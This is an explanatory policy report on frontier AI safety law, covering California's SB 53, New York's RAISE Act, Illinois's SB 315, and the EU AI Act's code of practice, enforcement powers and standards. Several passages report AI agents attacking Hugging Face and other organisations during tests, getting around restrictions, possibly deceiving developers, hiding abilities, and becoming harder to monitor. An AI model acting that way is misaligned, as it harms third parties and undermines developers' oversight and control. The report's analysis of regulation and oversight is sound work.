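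Defenders of the law reply that a developer can't weaken its framework quietly. It must publish and justify each material change, and the ban on misleading statements covers the justification. A company that claims testing showed a safeguard to be unnecessary, for example, must have done the testing. Employees, customers and legislators can compare the old and new versions. Gallagher also reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers the law's lack of prescription arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

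SB 53 keeps developers from changing their frameworks in secret, but publicity doesn't always stop the change. The law gives nobody the power to reject a bad justification. "Our competitors don't do this" would be enough if it were true and were the company's actual reason. Anthropic gave a longer version of this argument when it dropped its pledge, and it did not restore the pledge after the criticism that followed.

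### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing it without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

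These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report.

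OpenAI's defence depends heavily on its own judgment. It has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity in the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

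The good-faith exception covers statements, so it might protect OpenAI's claim to have followed its framework, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to comply. If a judge read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI could be liable even if it had honestly misread its own document. The attorney general would first have to persuade the judge to adopt that reading.

No official has publicly taken a side on the allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI maintains it complied.

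California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. A penalty requires a civil action, which would normally leave a public record, but an investigation could stay confidential. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

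Even the maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million, is small for these companies. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A company found to have broken its safety promises might lose more money through lost customers or later lawsuits than through the penalty.

### Incidents that developers need not report

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

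Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow because three of the four kinds it lists require actual harm. These are: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury; a catastrophic risk that materialises and does harm; and a developer's loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

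The fourth kind requires no injury. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models did get around restrictions, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real company. It is less clear that they deceived anybody, since they may have used every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

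Arnold and Llerena see a deeper problem in making companies establish deception or increased danger before they report, because officials often need a report to find out whether either occurred. A report under SB 53 wouldn't tell officials much anyway, because it must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events and security failures even when nobody is hurt, and would give agencies the power to investigate.

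In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes this as a surprising reversal. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. This requirement would cover events like the Hugging Face attack.

### New York and Illinois

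New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally went further than California's SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged the model itself as well as the developer's compliance with its own framework. Amendments in 2026 removed that prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws.

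| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
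| Who seeks the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the shorter deadline doesn't fix the gap in incident reporting. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit is the main difference. According to a fact sheet from the technology reseller Carahsoft, the developer must hire a qualified third party, with no financial interest in the company, to check whether it complies with its framework. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the company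 decides which redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and that state officials receive the redacted version too.

In the earlier example, an auditor in Illinois would probably discover that the developer had released its first model without the promised test, while California's attorney general might never hear of it unless an employee came forward. But the auditor would not object to the second model, because by then the developer had deleted the promise. Gallagher similarly expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, which she believes the company designed to be easy to follow.

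She would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as in US accounting. There the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes the accounting rules for public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Two separate California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside verification.

### Who can undo these laws

Each state's legislature can amend or repeal its own law, but the federal government is the more immediate threat. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force. The task force is to challenge state AI laws in court on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers burdensome, and threatened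 to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

The order did not repeal SB 53, because a president cannot cancel a state law by instructing federal officials. To block the law, the task force has to convince a judge. A federal agency can displace state law by regulation, but only within the powers that Congress gave it. The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested in September 2025 that it might try to do this. Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

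A challenge based on interstate commerce would face a difficult precedent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 also treats California and out-of-state companies alike. The federal government could try to distinguish the cases by arguing that a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

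Companies can bring constitutional challenges too. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, xAI sued over AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that the law took its property without compensation, violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and was too vague.

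In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. xAI had described its supposed trade secrets too generally to show that the law would destroy them, and the judge was not persuaded by its other arguments. The preliminary ruling assessed only xAI's chances of success, so the company could still win with better evidence. Other judges may consider the decision but don't have to follow it.

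The property argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact their trade secrets. The outcome of a free-speech argument is harder to predict. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to take a position on whether AI is catastrophically dangerous. California could answer that the Act requires companies to disclose facts about their own practices, and that holding businesses to their public claims is ordinary consumer protection.

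Congress has the clearest power to override the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Gallagher reports that the White House's legislative recommendations of 20 March 2026 again called for preemption but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification.

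Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027, when the Congress elected in November 2026 convenes. Under the Senate's usual rules, a new preemption bill would then need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, more than either party has alone. To win votes from the other party, its supporters will probably have to offer something, such as federal safety duties. SB 53 would yield to such a statute because it expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, which gives the executive branch a narrow way to avoid it without Congress.

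### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If states require different tests or reports, the developer must satisfy them all, and the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. States are also poorly placed to judge threats to national security. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy for such questions.

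Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good federal standard, but Broadband Breakfast quotes him as calling it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. States can also try out ideas that Congress might later adopt or avoid. From 2028, Illinois's experience will show whether independent audits find violations that companies had not disclosed.

The complaint that state laws conflict is fairly weak so far. The three states' laws share most of their definitions, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit should have little more to do to comply in the other two states. Conflicts could grow if more states pass laws or if one requires specific safeguards. The national security argument is stronger, but it supports federal regulation of frontier models, not a ban on state laws without a federal replacement.

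SB 53 already contains a possible compromise for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the federal text violates SB 53 if it doesn't comply with it. California's attorney general could therefore enforce federal guidance that carries no penalty of its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a broader version in SB 315, which also covers audits and the mitigation of catastrophic risk.

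## The European Union's code of practice and the Commission's powers

The European Commission can order a frontier model off the market under the AI Act, a power that California's attorney general lacks under SB 53. The Commission can also inspect a model and fine the developer. But the Act describes a developer's duties in a few lines. Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice and from the framework that each developer writes under it.

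### From the Act to a developer's own framework

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. (Open-source developers can escape some of the documentation duties.)

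Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models;
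- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the trade news site PPC Land, developers can estimate the figure from their hardware use or the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has since postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems but has not postponed these duties.

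Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages codes of practice that fill in such details. The only one so far was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover Article 53. The third, on safety and security, covers Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

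In that chapter, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk becomes a procedure:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that sets out levels of risk and which of them it will accept. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It looks for risks from its model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
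3. It tests the model and normally has independent outsiders test it too.
4. It continues developing or releases the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria.
5. It reports its reasoning and results to the AI Office when it releases the model.

Some of the code's requirements are much more specific. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer's security measures must include multi-factor authentication and restrictions on sharing accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

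The Commission also issued guidelines in July 2025 on who must meet the duties, including when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it. The Commission uses them to guide its enforcement, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains.

In Europe, as in California, the developer writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds. But the European Commission can find that a developer failed to meet Article 55 even if it followed its framework fully. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework therefore has to meet a stricter standard in Europe than in California.

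### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished more than two months late.

Developers commented on the drafts and attended workshops with the experts. They had a reason to cooperate, because Article 56 allows the Commission to impose common rules if a code is late or inadequate. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate.

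About 26 companies initially signed the code (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta remains subject to the Act, and the Commission can ask it the same questions it can ask any other provider.

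Signatories also have some say in how the code works in practice, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs.

### What signing changes

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that a company signals its intention to follow the code by signing it. The company may then rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but without the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would provide. The Commission can fine the company only for breaching the Act, not merely for breaking the code.

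The practical benefits of signing are larger. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission's guidelines support the expectation of less scrutiny. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies can expect more requests for information. It suggests that those companies compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps.

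Article 101 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to take a company's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. The article doesn't require those commitments to lower the fine, so the Commission could try to hold a broken commitment against a signatory.

Two hypothetical developers each sell a model with systemic risk in the EU, and both tested its cyber capabilities using only their own staff. Only one has signed the code. The AI Office asks both to explain their testing.

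| | The signatory | The non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What it sends | The framework and model report it prepared under the code | Its own explanation of how it meets Article 55 |
| What the AI Office checks first | Whether it followed the code | Whether its methods are adequate, probably by comparison with the code |
| The missing outside test | A departure from the code, unless one of the code's exceptions applies | No departure from anything it promised |
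| What the Commission must establish for a fine | A breach of the Act | A breach of the Act |

Signing the code helps a developer that does everything in it. It creates a problem for one that skips external testing, because a signatory must explain why it didn't run a test it had agreed to. A non-signatory that skips the same test can argue that Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it. The Act's preamble supports this argument by referring to "internal or independent external testing".

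The Commission could answer that Article 55 also requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, and that good practice now includes outside testers. The code would be its best evidence of that practice. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has already gone further, telling Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

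Article 55's wording does not support a claim that strong. If the Commission acted on that claim against a developer that had refused to sign the voluntary code, such as Meta, part of the code would in effect bind that developer unless a court disagreed.

The code and guidelines may constrain the Commission more than they constrain developers. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines on how it will set fines. It can't depart from them in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A signatory that had followed the code could cite this ruling if the Commission tried to fine it for doing what the Commission had called adequate.

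### The powers since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026, the Commission had to negotiate with each company for access to its models. The Decoder reported that talks with OpenAI were under way but that cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult. The Commission can now require access, and it has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

**Information requests.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.

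Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's answers were insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risk. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how developers must provide access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that, under the draft, access could extend to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model.

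Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine developers for negligent as well as deliberate breaches, and for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

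Article 93 also lets the Commission settle with a developer facing an order. If the developer offers to take specific measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding by decision. The developer would write the commitment itself, as it does its safety framework, but could not withdraw it by amending a document. If the developer broke the commitment, the Commission could take that into account when setting a fine.

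The European Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and let it respond before imposing a fine. But the Commission can investigate and request measures before it opens formal proceedings, so a developer that faces no proceedings may still have been investigated or asked to take measures.

### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

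The Commission sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission contacted companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

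Some leading developers received no request at that stage. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request when the AI Office is supervising AI systems rather than the underlying models. For models, however, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so ignoring the letter would be risky despite its heading. Virkkunen later confirmed that every company had replied.

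On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall models. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which quotes AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

By then OpenAI and Anthropic were the obvious candidates for an investigation. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations before making them public. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent each company a formal request. Constantin (2026) summarised that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify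 it.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

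Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also suspected that developers didn't always know what their own agents were doing, which would limit what a reporting duty can reveal, since companies can't report what they haven't noticed.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluation, order or fine under these rules, or found that either company broke the Act.

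It is hard to tell whether the Act has changed what developers do. Regnier argues that it already works because it has forced companies to give regulators information, but The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* notes that he wouldn't give details. Even if he is right, this shows only that companies tell the Commission more than before, not that they train or test models differently.

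### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't cover their models' attacks on other organisations, because the attacks happened during tests and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have warned that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". But Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

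The Commission has three ways to argue this, and none of them is certain to succeed.

The most promising argument applies when a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe. The exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market, and a developer's duty to manage systemic risk continues after release. But this argument offers little help with a model the company has never released.

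The Commission can also argue that an agent breaking into a real company counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion doesn't cover. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

Finally, it could focus on what the developer did before the test. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This fits the code well, because signatories must manage risk throughout a model's life, but it fits Article 2 less well. The code can't extend the Act to conduct that the Act excludes.

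Virkkunen says that companies must always report incidents, which is hard to reconcile with LawAI's narrower reading of the Act. The Commission can act on its own reading for now, but that reading isn't final.

### The Court of Justice

A developer that objects to a fine or an order from the Commission under the AI Act can challenge it in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. National courts can also ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act when its meaning is at issue in their own cases.

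The courts' power is greatest over fines. Under Article 101 they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals could end up paying more. If a developer challenges an order to withdraw a model, the courts can annul the order but can't replace it with their own.

Neither the code nor the guidelines bind the courts, so a judge could decide that Article 55 requires less than the code does, or that a developer broke the Act despite following the code. That developer would have a good argument for a small fine or none, because the Commission had told it the code was adequate.

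The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on Articles 53 or 55 yet, and the Commission has imposed no fine for it to review. A first judgment could take years, and until then the Commission's interpretation matters most to a developer's lawyers. Challenging a Commission decision doesn't automatically suspend it, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model would have to do so unless a judge suspended the order.

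### Did developers write their own rules?

Critics object that developers helped write the code by which the Commission now judges them. The Act gave developers a special role in the drafting. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite them to "participate" in drafting a code, while academics and civil society groups may "support the process". In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that developers had attended dedicated workshops with the lead drafters while other participants had much less access.

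Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected to the code's content, arguing that the third draft made it largely voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code still focuses mainly on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. This focus is consistent with industry influence but doesn't prove it, since many independent safety researchers have the same priorities.

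The usual defence of involving developers in drafting the code is that only they can see how often their monitoring catches a misbehaving agent, or what it would cost to keep a training run off the internet. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, makes this kind of argument, and Markus Anderljung later helped lead the code's working group on governance. If the experts drafting the code had ignored the companies, they might have required tests that didn't work.

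The industry did not get everything it wanted in the code. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, still called the burden disproportionate after the final version came out, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the code goes beyond what the company was already doing.

The defence of letting developers propose their own measures is convincing on technical questions, such as how to test a model or secure its weights. It is much weaker on how much risk the public should bear. The code lets each developer propose its own answer to that question, though developers have no special expertise in it. The AI Office can reject a bad answer, so a lot depends on whether it has the staff and political support to do so.

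The EU AI Office has a small staff for its job. AFP puts it at about 125 people, while Agence Europe reported more than 140, of whom just over 40 worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

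Pour Demain also signed an open letter, described by Uuk, which points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to check those claims independently, for example on computing power and test results. Independent checks would address much of the criticism, because who wrote a test matters less if someone else can repeat it.

Political support for enforcement is harder to measure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The Commission could reduce the risk of a confrontation by settling for binding commitments, but the developers would again make the initial proposals.

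Developers also want a leading role in whatever comes after the code. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that major companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are pressing for industry-led safety standards.

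## Technical standards in Europe, the United States and China

Frontier developers have a practical reason to want industry-led standards in Europe, since following a harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act, which signing the code of practice does not. But the Commission's first request for AI standards covered high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not frontier models. The committee responsible ran so late that the EU changed the dates in the AI Act.

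### How a European standard gains legal effect

In May 2023 the Commission sent that request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC assigned the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

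A draft becomes a harmonised standard in four stages:

1. Experts from the national bodies agree on a text.
2. The national bodies collect public comments and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against its request and the Act.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

For example, the Act requires software that ranks job applicants to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard could specify which errors to measure and on which groups of applicants. A company that followed the standard would be presumed to meet the accuracy requirement, so an authority that wanted to penalise it would have to show that the software fell short of the Act anyway. The presumption would not extend to human oversight unless the standard covered that too.

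A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must have an outside body do so. This gives providers a strong financial reason to follow the standards, even though they are nominally voluntary.

### The late standards and the Digital Omnibus

JTC 21 missed its deadline by a wide margin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let it skip the final vote on some delayed standards, hoping to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026.

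The Commission sent its request before the Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act, so the drafters started from a text that was still changing. They also couldn't simply adopt international standards, because most of those help an organisation manage risks to itself, whereas the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 works by consensus, and it is hard to reach consensus on how much risk to a fundamental right is acceptable.

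In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the law's timetable to the committee's progress, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and no later than 2 December 2027.

The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems would otherwise have started six days later.

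JTC 21's delay led lawmakers to postpone the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, though the committee had no power to postpone them itself. The Act never made the duties conditional on standards, so companies could in principle have complied without them, but lawmakers didn't want companies to face the duties before they had detailed instructions. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when a standards body misses its deadline, and these create the same presumption of conformity as standards, but the Commission sought a postponement instead.

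With fixed dates the committee has less influence. If it is late again, the duties will start anyway unless the EU passes another amendment.

The delay matters less to frontier developers because the high-risk rules depend on how a company uses AI. The National Law Review lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. OpenAI would face the rules if it sold a system for screening job applicants, but not merely for training a very capable model.

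### Two rulings on whether a standard is law

Private associations write harmonised standards, so it was long unclear whether those standards counted as EU law. The Court of Justice largely settled the question in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), which held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

Irish Asphalt supplied crushed rock to go under the building. The floors and ceilings later cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The builder sued for breach of contract, and the parties disagreed about whether the rock met a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the latter had the power to interpret such a standard.

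The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and given it legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal. The Court also held that, when deciding in the contract dispute whether the rock was of merchantable quality, the Irish courts did not have to presume that rock meeting the standard was fit for use.

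If JTC 21's standards are unclear, the Court of Justice can therefore decide what they mean, whatever the committee intended. A customer could also sue over a defective AI system even if it met every standard. The ruling also led the Commission to check drafts more closely before citing them, and industry groups have blamed those checks for further delays.

The second case concerned who may read the standards. Two nonprofits that campaign for public access to the law, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. National standards bodies sell these texts, and the Commission refused in order to protect the copyright in them. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

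In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people may need to read them to find out what the law requires. The Court did not decide whether copyright can exist in a harmonised standard.

Once the Commission cites an AI standard, a rejected job applicant should be able to get a copy and check what the employer's software had to do. In the United States, by contrast, readers may still have to pay for standards that federal rules incorporate. The ruling also threatens an important source of income for standards bodies. Many European standards reproduce texts from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, and both bodies have asked the General Court to annul a later Commission decision to release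 some of these standards.

### American statutes that borrow standards

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40 of the EU AI Act, so a standard gains legal force only when a particular law refers to it. Legislators most often refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

Congress directed NIST to develop its framework in a 2020 law, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) recounts. The framework, which came out in January 2023, sorts a company's work into four functions:

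- Govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks.
- Map: work out what a system is for and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test for those harms.
- Manage: choose which risks to treat, and how.

It sets no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has firmer requirements, and a company can hire an accredited auditor to certify that it meets them. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and internal reviews, so a certified developer could still release a model with weak safeguards.

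California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it does not require them to adopt any of those standards.

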